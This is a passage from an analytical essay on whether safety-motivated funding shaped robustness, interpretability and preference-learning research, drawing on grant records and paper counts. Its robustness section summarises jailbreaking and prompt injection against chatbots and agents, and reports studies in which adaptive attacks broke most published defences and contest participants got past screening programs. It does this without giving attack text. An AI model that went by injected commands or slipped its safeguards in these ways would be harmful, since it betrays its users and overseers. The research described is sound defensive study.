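The safety case is therefore a better reason than the stop-sign example to care about worst-case behaviour. But it is no better at justifying the usual rules, which allow only small changes to normal inputs. A language model in training can produce any text, and a disaster doesn't have to begin with a normal input altered by 0.007 per pixel. If the safety case is right, researchers should have moved away from studying small changes sooner.

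Some safety-motivated researchers did move away from studying only small changes to images. In September 2018 Christiano, Goodfellow, Carlini and three others proposed a contest in which attackers could try to fool a classifier with any picture that people would clearly recognise as a bird or a bicycle. In 2022 Redwood Research trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, as a stand-in for a system that must never fail. Adversarial training doubled the time that contractors using a special tool needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26. They still found failures, so the project improved reliability but did not come close to guaranteeing it.

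### Language models

Language models have given robustness researchers real attackers to defend against. People try to talk chatbots into producing dangerous instructions (jailbreaking) and hide commands in web pages or emails that an AI agent will read (prompt injection). These are ordinary security problems, and a company can want to stop them without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

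Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and measure.

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a successful attack | A wrong label | A harmful answer, which is a matter of judgement |
| What the attacker may do | Make small changes to a given image | Write any text, or sometimes retrain the model |
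| How researchers find the strongest attacks | Calculation | Often human ingenuity |
| How they measure a defence | Accuracy on fixed test images | Verdicts from people or another AI model |

Most guarantees are also impossible without a fixed set of permitted attacks. The proof in the example with small weights works because the attacker can change each pixel by only 0.1. Nobody has a comparable limit for text. Defences therefore rely on training against known attacks or on separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. Rando and colleagues write that nobody can analyse the security of these defences in a well-defined way.

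They also distinguish average-case from worst-case progress. Newer models resist most casual attempts to get harmful answers better than older ones, but determined people can still succeed with most of them. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic, where Rando and Carlini now work, reported that new screening programs had cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a public contest soon afterwards, four participants still got through every level.

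In October 2025 a group that included Carlini and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 recent defences for language models. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. The group adapted its attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Something similar had happened earlier with image classifiers. By Gilmer's count, researchers had broken over 18 defences by 2018.

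Gilmer's group had criticised researchers for studying a toy problem and calling it security. Rando and colleagues now worry that the field has moved too far from such problems. They accept that demonstrating real attacks is useful, but think narrower problems with clear rules would be better for scientific progress. Others reply that the field is finally studying the real problem. Both sides could be right, because work on a toy problem can be good science even if it doesn't protect anyone.

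### How much credit robustness allows

The safety community deserves almost no credit for the existence of robustness research. Security researchers had developed attacks and defences by 2004, and two groups with motives other than safety found adversarial examples within three months of each other. Distributional shift was an established topic long before 2016.

The case that safety concern sped up the work is weak for adversarial examples and somewhat stronger for robustness to changed conditions. Without Steinhardt or the OpenAI blog post, work on adversarial examples would probably have been delayed by months at most, because so many others were doing it for security reasons. Later funding from philanthropic grants and DARPA's GARD programme may have made more difference than the early papers. Hendrycks's tests for changed conditions plausibly arrived a year or two earlier than they otherwise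 would have, but that estimate depends on how much weight he gave to the safety agenda, and one citation is thin evidence of that.

The safety community's strongest claim is that it influenced the direction of robustness research. It gave researchers a reason to care about rare failures, unrestricted inputs and mistakes in learned rewards when most papers were about small changes to images. Even so, much of the shift towards language models would have happened without it once companies released chatbots and agents that strangers could manipulate. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

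Much of the field also still works on its earlier subjects. Waseda University's entries for August 2026 include papers on recognising traffic signs, on the robustness of compressed networks, and on attacks on models that many devices train together.

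## Funding records: who paid for which research, and when

Philanthropists and government agencies usually publish the date, size and purpose of their grants. Companies rarely say how much they spend on a research topic. The public record can therefore show whether safety-motivated grants reached a field before or after it began to grow, but it omits much of the spending behind the most influential work.

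### The first safety grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then pledged $10 million for such research. In its call for proposals, the institute described this aim as a significant expansion of AI research, which had until then focused on techniques that were neutral with respect to purpose.

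In the summer of 2015, 37 of nearly 300 applicants won grants totaling about $7 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The institute's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million.

All three fields received some of this money. Three projects were about learning what people want by watching how they behave. Owain Evans, for example, wanted algorithms that could do this even though people procrastinate and plan badly. Christiano won a grant to study systems that act as a human operator would have acted if one had been involved. Both projects addressed the problem of goals that nobody can write down, as RLHF later did, but neither used RLHF's comparisons between clips.

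In interpretability, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University proposed to make AI systems explain their decisions. In robustness, Stefano Ermon wanted worst-case guarantees for systems that reason about probabilities, and Thomas Dietterich wanted systems that detect unexpected changes and ask people for help.

Open Philanthropy, a second funder of the competition, noted that many of the projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. Much of the money went to other subjects. Nick Bostrom's centre for AI strategy received $1.5 million, and other winners studied law, economics and autonomous weapons.

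### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the 2015 competition while it was still part of the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes AI safety at that time as a "nascent field". Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

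Larger grants soon followed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.5 million to launch Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studies how machines can learn people's preferences. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years to OpenAI. The first RLHF paper appeared that June, so this grant can't have started the project, though it may have helped pay for the later work on language models. The grant was small compared with the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had already announced, and Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through its partnership with OpenAI, which included a board seat, than through the money.

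Open Philanthropy also funded doctoral students. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists about $1.1 million for seven students, and Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* lists about $1.8 million for eleven. The five classes from 2018 to 2022 received about $8.9 million for 41 students, or roughly $217,000 per student. The fellows could choose their own topics, so this money can't be assigned to one field.

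Funding for robustness was indirect at first. According to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, Percy Liang received a grant in 2017 and a later one of $1.5 million. Liang, Steinhardt and Raghunathan developed their certified defence soon after the first grant. In December 2019, Steinhardt's new group at Berkeley received $1.1 million for work on robustness, learning values and combining different people's preferences, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*.

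Most grants specifically for adversarial robustness date from 2021 onwards. The largest was $1.43 million from Open Philanthropy to Mądry's group at MIT. Open Philanthropy also gave $330,000 to David Wagner, a security researcher at Berkeley, and $330,792 to Dimitris Tsipras, who had worked with Mądry on adversarial training. Robin Jia received $320,000 in August 2021, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. The descriptions of all four grants present robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". These four grants, two to Raghunathan, and a $114,000 follow-up from Open Philanthropy to Cihang Xie for two graduate students total just under $3 million.

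### The 2021 call and what it asked for

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited academics, companies and independent researchers to submit proposals for up to $1 million over two years. Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published the interpretability section of the call, written by Olah, as *Interpretability*. It asked for research aimed at "mechanistically understanding neural networks". Among other conditions, applicants should map a network's weights to algorithms that people can understand, and prefer a rigorous account of one small part to a looser account of the whole. Their methods should be able to find unexpected algorithms, without assuming in advance what the network computes.

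An ordinary probe would not meet that last condition, because the researcher chooses the concept before training it. The call therefore favoured Olah's approach over much of the older work on language models. It also raised the question of whether researchers could "unfold" a network so that each neuron had a single meaning. Two years later, researchers attempted something close to this with sparse autoencoders.

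According to the call, researchers had achieved little. They had reverse-engineered about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that was the best-understood network. The largest circuit they had worked out had about 50,000 weights, compared with the 175 billion in GPT-3.

Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists grants totaling $16.6 million but does not divide the total by field. The interpretability recipients included David Bau, who had led the work on network dissection, and Belinkov, the BlackboxNLP founder who later complained that newcomers ignored earlier research. Seven others, including Samuel Bowman of New York University, received money to improve human feedback. Open Philanthropy's earlier version of the list, under the same title, gave a total of $14.5 million and did not yet include Belinkov.

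Bau later received another $562,128 for research on interpreting large language models. Open Philanthropy also gave $737,000 for interpretability research, teaching materials and mentoring to a group led by Atticus Geiger, who had helped develop activation patching in 2020. So a considerable share of the safety money for interpretability went to academics who were already established in the field.

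In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a larger call for proposals, planning to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research over five months. The call covered 21 topics, including jailbreaks, monitoring a model's activations and how models represent concepts.

### Smaller funders and the MATS programme

The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants, often to individuals who want a few months to learn about AI safety or try a project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund usually gives to organisations, and most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute. Neither fund sorts its grants into interpretability, robustness and preference learning, so anyone totalling the grants for one of these fields would have to judge which ones belong to it.

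MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, has probably influenced interpretability more than a comparison of budgets would suggest, because a modest stipend may change someone's career more than a large grant changes an established laboratory's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS as a key route into the field since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. They also report that charities linked to effective altruism have distributed millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and that student societies at elite universities discuss the subject over free meals.

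### Military and national science funding

The military agency DARPA drew up its explainable AI programme in 2015 and funded research under it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the aim was for users to understand AI systems and trust them appropriately. In its budget request for 2020, DARPA (2019) argued that commanders and soldiers would not feel confident using systems that could not explain their decisions.

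The programme received $17.4 million in the 2018 budget year and $18.8 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $26.1 million for 2020. Its 2018 budget alone was larger than the total for all topics in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* (Daigle, 2017) reported that one contractor, Charles River Analytics, won close to $8 million over four years. That is more than all 37 winners of the 2015 safety competition received together.

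DARPA budgeted similar amounts for Assured Autonomy, a programme to guarantee that machines that learn, including vehicles, behave safely in uncertain conditions. It budgeted $15.7 million for 2018 and $17.5 million for 2019, and requested $25.6 million for 2020. This work overlaps with robustness research, and DARPA called its goal "safety", but it meant dependable military machines rather than protection against a catastrophe from advanced AI.

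In 2019 DARPA started GARD, a programme on defending AI systems against deception. DARPA (2019) justified it with the example of an altered stop sign, which Gilmer and colleagues had criticised as unrealistic the previous year. DARPA's *GARD* describes adversarial AI as a "rapidly proliferating field", so this programme too came after the growth had begun. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. DARPA's Matt Turek said that researchers at Google had helped create some of the programme's algorithms.

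Civilian agencies also paid for robustness research. In 2018 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began a five-year, $10 million Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, led from Penn State, to study attacks on AI systems and defences against them.

### Public programmes with private money

Funders' motives are harder to classify when public agencies and philanthropists pay together. In 2023, NSF announced $20 million over two years for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the programme. If the $20 million included this, philanthropy supplied a quarter of it.

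Some of the call's language resembles the safety community's, including a warning about systems "competently achieving unintended objectives" and a suggestion that researchers might need to reverse-engineer models to find unexpected behaviour. The call also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, the usual reason for studying adversarial examples.

The awards looked more conventional. The NSF announced 11 projects totaling $10.9 million, many of them about robots, self-driving cars or other autonomous systems, and one mainly about power grids. Two were about generative AI, and none of the project summaries mentioned reverse-engineering a model. Philanthropists may have influenced the NSF's request for proposals more than the proposals it received, since the applicants were largely engineers with established interests in reliability.

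Government safety institutes have also added funding, but too recently to explain the fields' growth. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million from public and private backers, including Anthropic and Amazon. In the United States, Granted AI, which sells software for writing grant applications, reported in 2026 that DARPA and the NSF were planning a joint programme called AI Forge, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also involved. The company expected grants of $750,000 to $3 million for university projects on subjects such as interpretability and adversarial robustness.

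### Amounts and dates compared

The amounts below should not be added up, because some are awards and others are plans, and the periods differ.

| Programme | Date | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety-motivated** | | | |
| Future of Life Institute, first round | 2015 | $6.5–7 million | All three fields, policy, economics |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | About $5.5 million | Mainly preference learning |
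| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | General support |
| Open Philanthropy fellowships | 2018–2022 | About $8.9 million | Chosen by students |
| Grants to Steinhardt and Liang | 2019, 2021 | $2.6 million | Robustness, preferences, general safety |
| Seven grants on adversarial robustness | Mostly from 2021 | $3 million | Robustness |
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 call | Awards from 2022 | $16.6 million | Interpretability, human feedback, honesty, risk measurement |
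| Later grants to Bau and Geiger | From 2022 | $1.3 million | Interpretability |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | 2025 | About $40 million planned | Technical safety |
| **Other motives** | | | |
| DARPA, explainable AI | 2018–2020 | $62.3 million, including a request | Interpretability |
| DARPA, Assured Autonomy | 2018–2020 | $58.8 million, including a request | Reliability of autonomous machines |
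| NSF trustworthy learning centre | From 2018 | $10 million | Robustness, security |
| DARPA, GARD | 2024 only | $10 million requested | Robustness |
| **Mixed** | | | |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023–2024 | $20 million planned | Robustness, reliability |
| UK Alignment Project | 2025 | About £15 million | Alignment |

On the question of what caused the growth, the dates are more informative than the totals.

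| Field | Rapid growth | First large safety grant |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | From about 2015 | None specifically for it; one small project in 2015 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | After 2021 | Awards from the 2021 call, April 2022 |
| Robustness | From about 2015–2016 | Liang, 2017; specifically for adversarial robustness, about 2021 |
| Preference learning | From 2022 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016; OpenAI, 2017 |

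Safety grants did not start the boom in robustness research. The main grants came about five years after it began, and even the small ones awarded in 2015 came after both discoveries of adversarial examples. Explainable AI also grew rapidly without large safety grants, and DARPA's programme began two years after that growth started.

Grants for mechanistic interpretability arrived at about the same time as the field grew. They may well have helped it spread through universities, but researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had already published the Circuits thread and the first mechanistic work on transformers.

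Preference learning is the only one of the three fields in which large safety grants clearly came before the growth, by five or six years. That timing is consistent with safety money having played an important role, but it doesn't show that it did, because OpenAI had other backers and the Berkeley centre mostly studied different methods.

### What a grant adds to existing research

Suppose a professor with four students already studies how small changes to images fool classifiers, using money from the NSF. A safety funder gives the laboratory $330,000 over three years, enough for roughly one more student. At the end, the professor reports six papers that acknowledge the grant:

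- Two are by the new student, on rare failures of language models. Nobody would have written them without the grant, so this is new work.
- One is by a student who joined the new project instead of writing a paper on medical imaging. This is moved work.
- Three are about small changes to images. The laboratory would have written them anyway, but they now begin with a paragraph on the dangers of advanced AI. This is relabelled work.

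The three relabelled papers appear in the report because researchers normally thank all their funders, even those whose money a paper did not need.

| Papers over three years | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to images | 5 | 5 |
| Rare failures of language models | 0 | 3 |
| Medical imaging | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 10 |

The grant adds three robustness papers, so its additionality for that field is 3/6, or 50%. It adds only two papers to research as a whole, because medical imaging loses one, so its overall additionality is 2/6, or 33%. Counting the papers that acknowledge the grant would give 100%.

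These figures also depend on what happens outside the laboratory. If the new student would otherwise have written two similar papers on robustness at another university, the field gains only one paper and the additionality falls to 17%. If DARPA would have funded the same proposal, the safety grant adds nothing directly, though it frees DARPA's money for something else. If a student already in the field had switched from images to language models, robustness research would have changed direction without growing.

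Mądry's group published its paper on adversarial training in 2017, with NSF support, well before it received $1.43 million from Open Philanthropy. The grant probably paid for more robustness research than the group would otherwise have done, but Mądry had already taken up the subject without it.

When Raghunathan became one of the first fellows in 2018, Open Philanthropy described her as a second-year doctoral student interested in making machine learning "provably reliable and fair". It later gave $87,829 for her postdoctoral research and $343,235 for her group at Carnegie Mellon. She was working on robustness before any of these grants. But Open Philanthropy had supported her adviser, Liang, since 2017, so her early work may not show what she would have done without safety funding.

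### Whether grantees changed their topics

The most useful evaluation is Open Philanthropy's review of the 2015 competition, written about a year and a half after the projects began. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, found nine projects that looked promising and seemed unlikely to have happened without the money. He thought four others were particularly likely to help the field grow. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. At least some of the six policy and strategy projects might also have gone ahead without funding from the competition.

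Dewey had little confidence in these judgements because he had not studied the projects in depth. He was also assessing a programme he had helped to run, and the Future of Life Institute's staff reviewed the text before publication. Even so, he acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while the researchers continue what they would have done anyway, as in the example of relabelled work.

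The review also found that about eight of the 37 projects were below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute its $1,186,000, but the organisers might have funded some of them without this money by cutting other grants. Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, may have made more difference by joining the selection panel than the money did. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, and according to the review, four of them eventually received grants largely because of his support.

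Dietterich gave a more enthusiastic account when he won his grant, saying it would "launch work on the 'unknown unknowns'", meaning situations that a system's designers had not anticipated. But grant winners have a reason to stress what is new, and he had already published research on detecting anomalies in 2013. The grant may have expanded an interest he already had rather than created a new one.

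A stronger test would compare grantees with unsuccessful applicants. Open Philanthropy's fellowship would suit this test because it had more than 1,100 applications for 30 places between 2018 and 2021. In 2020, more than 380 people applied for ten places, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*. The test would have to compare grantees with applicants who narrowly missed selection, because the selectors favoured people who already cared about AI's long-term effects.

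Private money might also have changed what governments funded. After the 2015 open letter, an NSF official contacted Russell, who argued for including language like the letter's in a call for research on systems that monitor themselves. Open Philanthropy's staff suspected a link between publicity about the safety competition and DARPA's explainable AI programme, but said they had no specific evidence. The timing is consistent with a link, since DARPA formulated the programme in 2015. However, DARPA's stated reasons were about military users, and explainable AI was already growing.

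### Objections to philanthropic influence

In a 2022 Wired article, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, argued that wealthy supporters of effective altruism were setting the agenda for AI research. In her view, they directed money and talented students towards hypothetical dangers from superhuman AI, and helped fund companies building the large models they claimed to fear. She argued that harms already happening, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers, received less attention.

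In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the safety community's forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another, so people who join the community through them tend to adopt the same moral beliefs and the same ideas about which research matters.

The 2021 call gives this criticism some support. A leading advocate of mechanistic interpretability wrote the conditions for academics applying for interpretability grants, and they favoured the kind of research he did. The call also fits Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of why language researchers adopted the label "mechanistic".

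But funders sometimes supported approaches other than their own. They funded Bau and Belinkov, whose earlier work looked for concepts that researchers had chosen in advance. The fellowship gave students a "broad mandate" to decide which research was valuable, and Catherine, a member of Open Philanthropy's technical AI staff, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that most fellows were not early-career "AI safety" researchers. Government funders steer research too, and DARPA did so on a larger scale when it asked for explanations that soldiers could use. Gebru's own institute relies on foundation grants, so her objection is better read as one about which goals philanthropists support, and how few people choose those goals, than about philanthropy in general.

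The critics' complaint that safety money distorted the academic agenda conflicts with the funders' worry that grantees merely relabelled their work. If grantees changed only their introductions, the money did little to distort the agenda and deserves little credit for the research. It deserves more credit for the fields' direction if it did redirect the agenda, whether or not the change was good. The 2015 review suggests some of both, but the larger programmes since then have not published enough detail to measure the proportions.

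### Spending inside companies

Company spending is the biggest gap in the record. Google paid for much of the early work on adversarial examples, and OpenAI paid for the Circuits thread and most of the research that led to RLHF. No grants database records this spending by topic. Payroll records wouldn't show which work was motivated by safety concern, since Google Brain employed both Olah and Goodfellow.

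Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, in a round led by Tallinn, and $580 million in April 2022, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who was then a major donor to effective altruism. These were investments rather than grants, but both men were concerned about dangerous AI. Anthropic has not published what share of the combined $704 million it spent on interpretability, but 5% would be about $35 million, more than twice the total for all topics in the 2021 call.

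Even complete funding records would be a poor measure of influence, because some of the most important research was cheap. In the 2017 RLHF experiments, for example, the human comparisons and computing cost very little, and the main expense was employing people who thought the experiment was worth trying.

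## Publication and citation records

Companies that keep their research budgets secret often still publish papers, so paper counts cover some of the work that funding records miss. They can also show year by year when a field grew. But counting requires deciding which papers are "safety" research, and most studies classify papers by topic, not motive.

### Deciding which papers count

The largest counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes the method. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then chose rules, many based on keywords, that identified safety articles with at least 74% precision. It used these rules to label a larger set of articles and trained a classifier on those labels.

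ETO counts work on getting AI systems to do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects as AI safety research. That includes work on robustness, explainability, badly specified rewards and bias. ETO leaves out most work on privacy and normally leaves out research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might not count. A study of unfair hiring software would count, regardless of its authors' views on catastrophic risk.

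Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked at almost exactly the three fields in question, with "reward learning" in place of preference learning. They used a CSET map that sorts papers into clusters according to which papers cite each other:

1. They listed keywords such as "adversarial example", "explainab\*" and "human feedback", and found 42 clusters, mostly about AI, in which at least 5% of papers contained one.
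2. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters.
3. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of these, and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

| Field | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 92% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 84% |
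| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 63–72% |

The shares are averages weighted by cluster size. Reward learning has a range because Toner and Acharya give two different estimates for one of its clusters, 81% in one place and 56% in another. They also thought reward learning fitted awkwardly under "AI safety", because much of the work was about robots and had other aims, such as making a robot more responsive to its user.

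During screening, they removed a cluster on language processing because they judged only about 16% of it relevant and found it hard to separate relevant from irrelevant work. Much of the older research on what language models represent may therefore be missing from the interpretability total.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. The safety list included interpretability, explainability and human feedback, while the ethics list included fairness and privacy. On papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords had a false positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they used a language model to check every match. This cut the total from 11,831 papers to 6,442, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords.

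Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, started instead with the alignment community's own literature, which they collected by hand. The number of papers in this collection from the preprint server arXiv seemed to fall after 2019, but the fall disappeared once they used a classifier trained on the collection to find papers they had missed. Anyone relying on the hand-collected papers alone would have wrongly concluded that the field was shrinking.

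### Growth under different definitions

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted interpretability papers at ACL and EMNLP, another leading conference on language processing. They included any paper mainly aimed at understanding how language systems behave or work internally. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 LessWrong analysis, counted preprints containing particular phrases. For mechanistic interpretability, the phrases included the term itself and "sparse autoencoders".

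| Count | Period | Total growth | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, safety in the broad sense | 2017–2022 | 315% | 33% |
| ETO, safety in the broad sense | 2018–2023 | 312% | 33% |
| *Genealogy*, safety phrases | 2021–2023 | 154% | 59% |
| Mosbach and colleagues, interpretability | 2020–2023 | 78% | 21% |
| *Genealogy*, mechanistic interpretability phrases | 2020–2023 | About 270% | 54% |

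The last two rows cover the same three years and closely related subjects, but the percentage growth in one is more than three times that in the other. Mosbach and colleagues counted 90 papers in 2020 and 160 in 2023, while the *Genealogy* has about 34 in 2020 and 125 in 2023. The label "mechanistic" was new in 2020, so a count based on it starts close to zero. If a linguist who has studied attention heads for years begins to call the work mechanistic, the *Genealogy*'s count rises without any change in Mosbach's. The *Genealogy* first searched for plain "interpretability", but dropped the term because it matched so much general machine learning.

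According to ETO's Research Almanac, the number of safety articles with an American author grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 365% for China and 1,481% for India. India started from a low base, so its percentage exaggerates its contribution. American and British institutions received most of the safety grants with public records, so those grants can't directly explain the growth in China and India.

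The Almanac's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes IBM, Tencent and Robert Bosch, a maker of car parts, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Bosch published 93 of these articles in six years and Baidu, in tenth place, published 76. The list is good evidence that many companies want reliable AI for ordinary commercial reasons, but it is a poor measure of influence because OpenAI and Anthropic published much of their best-known research on their own websites.

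Counting people gives a smaller increase than counting papers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Over the same period, the *Genealogy*'s yearly total of safety preprints grew almost ninefold, from 427 to 3,813. It is much more plausible that most of the additional papers came from researchers whom the estimate leaves out than that each person became more than four times as productive, though the two sources define the field differently.

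### Correcting for the growth of AI research

A field can grow quickly just because the science around it is growing. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports the growth of 315% between 2017 and 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research as a whole more than doubled in those years. The growth in safety's share of AI research is

growth in share = (1 + growth of safety papers) / (1 + growth of all AI papers) − 1

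If AI research had exactly doubled, the growth in share would be 4.15/2 − 1, or about 108%. AI research more than doubled, so 108% is an upper limit. If it had grown by 150%, for example, the growth in share would be 4.15/2.5 − 1, or 66%.

Suppose there were 100 safety papers in 2017. An increase of 315% would bring the number to 415 in 2022. If safety had only kept pace with AI research, there would have been at least 200. So at least 100 of the 315 additional papers would be expected from the growth of AI research alone, which leaves at most 215 to explain.

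Safety concern is only one possible explanation for those 215 papers. ETO's definition also includes algorithmic bias, which attracted much public attention in the same years. In interpretability, the European Union came a close second to the United States. Toner and Acharya suggest this may be because the EU's 2016 privacy law seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

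Even after this growth, safety was a small part of AI research. ETO estimated its share at about 2% for 2017–2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports the same share for 2018–2023, when there were about 45,000 safety articles. Toner and Acharya's narrower clusters contained less than 1% of the papers in all AI clusters.

### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so 2023 was the first full year in which it could affect what researchers published. The yearly counts in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* are:

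| Preprints | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and related methods | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| All safety phrases, each paper counted once | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |

Nearly all the growth in preference learning came after ChatGPT. Only 68 of the 3,130 papers in the first row, or about 2%, date from 2021 or 2022. A search for RLHF and related methods found 25 papers from 2021, four years after OpenAI's 2017 paper. This fits the idea that the method needed better language models and a popular product before it could spread.

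The search terms make the jump look somewhat steeper than it was. They include "direct preference optimisation", a method introduced in 2023, but apparently not "preference-based reinforcement learning", the name that Wirth, Fürnkranz and others had used since the early 2010s. But the choice of search terms alone can't plausibly explain a 41-fold increase between 2022 and 2025.

The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability had a small rise before ChatGPT. It doubled between 2020 and 2021, when Olah's group turned to transformers, but grew by only 17% in 2022. More than half of the five-year total appeared in 2025.

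Robustness and explainable AI grew much earlier. Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. The number of papers rose slowly from about 2015 and rapidly from about 2017. The interpretability clusters also grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s. Reward learning grew more steadily, from a higher starting point, because roboticists had worked on it for years.

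### Citations of the founding papers

None of these studies tracks citations of the 2017 preference paper or the Circuits posts by year. Counts of RLHF preprints suggest that most citations of the 2017 paper came after ChatGPT, since few papers on the subject appeared before then. But the paper also interested researchers in games and robotics, and the counts would miss many of their papers.

Toner and Acharya did identify the most cited works in each group of clusters, as they stood in about 2021:

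- **Robustness:** The two papers on adversarial examples by Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues came first. Goodfellow's had more than 6,000 citations.
- **Interpretability:** A 2014 paper by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, on seeing what the inner layers of an image classifier respond to, had over twice as many citations as the next paper.
- **Reward learning:** The top three were a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations and two papers, from 2000 and 2004, on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches behaviour and infers the goal behind it.

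Stuart Russell co-wrote the 2000 paper, 16 years before he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The other works come from outside the safety community. The 2017 preference paper is not in the top three for reward learning, but Toner and Acharya warn that papers using deep reinforcement learning may be in a general cluster on that subject, which they did not include.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* belonged to a ninth cluster, on the risks and future of AI. It was the second most cited work there, after Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Citations therefore linked this safety agenda more closely to books about the long-term future than to technical papers on robustness. This suggests that most robustness researchers did not treat it as a founding text, though the map puts each paper in only one cluster, which is a poor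 fit for an agenda covering five different problems.

The influence of the Circuits posts is harder to trace through citations. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their citation data may miss influential posts from Anthropic and LessWrong, and they partly made up for this by asking 138 language researchers which works had influenced them. The influential works they discuss include Anthropic's 2021 account of how transformers work and Redwood Research's study of a circuit in GPT-2. So safety-motivated work reached academics who study language, including through channels that a citation index covers badly.

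### Whether citing papers mention catastrophic risk

No study described here counts how many citing papers mention catastrophic risk, but Mosbach and colleagues asked people why interpretability matters. The most common answers were understanding what models can and can't do (90%), explaining them to users (66%), making them more trustworthy (59%) and improving their capabilities (50%). People could give any of these answers whether they worried about catastrophe or had never thought about it.

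A researcher could easily take a random sample of 400 papers that cite the 2017 preference paper and count how many mention catastrophe or loss of control in their introductions. The margin of error would be at most about five percentage points. Comparing papers from before and after 2022 would show whether the original concern had spread along with the method or faded as RLHF became standard practice.

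The result would still need careful interpretation, because researchers can mention catastrophe to please a funder, as with relabelled work, or leave it out to please a reviewer.

### Why citations mislead about cause

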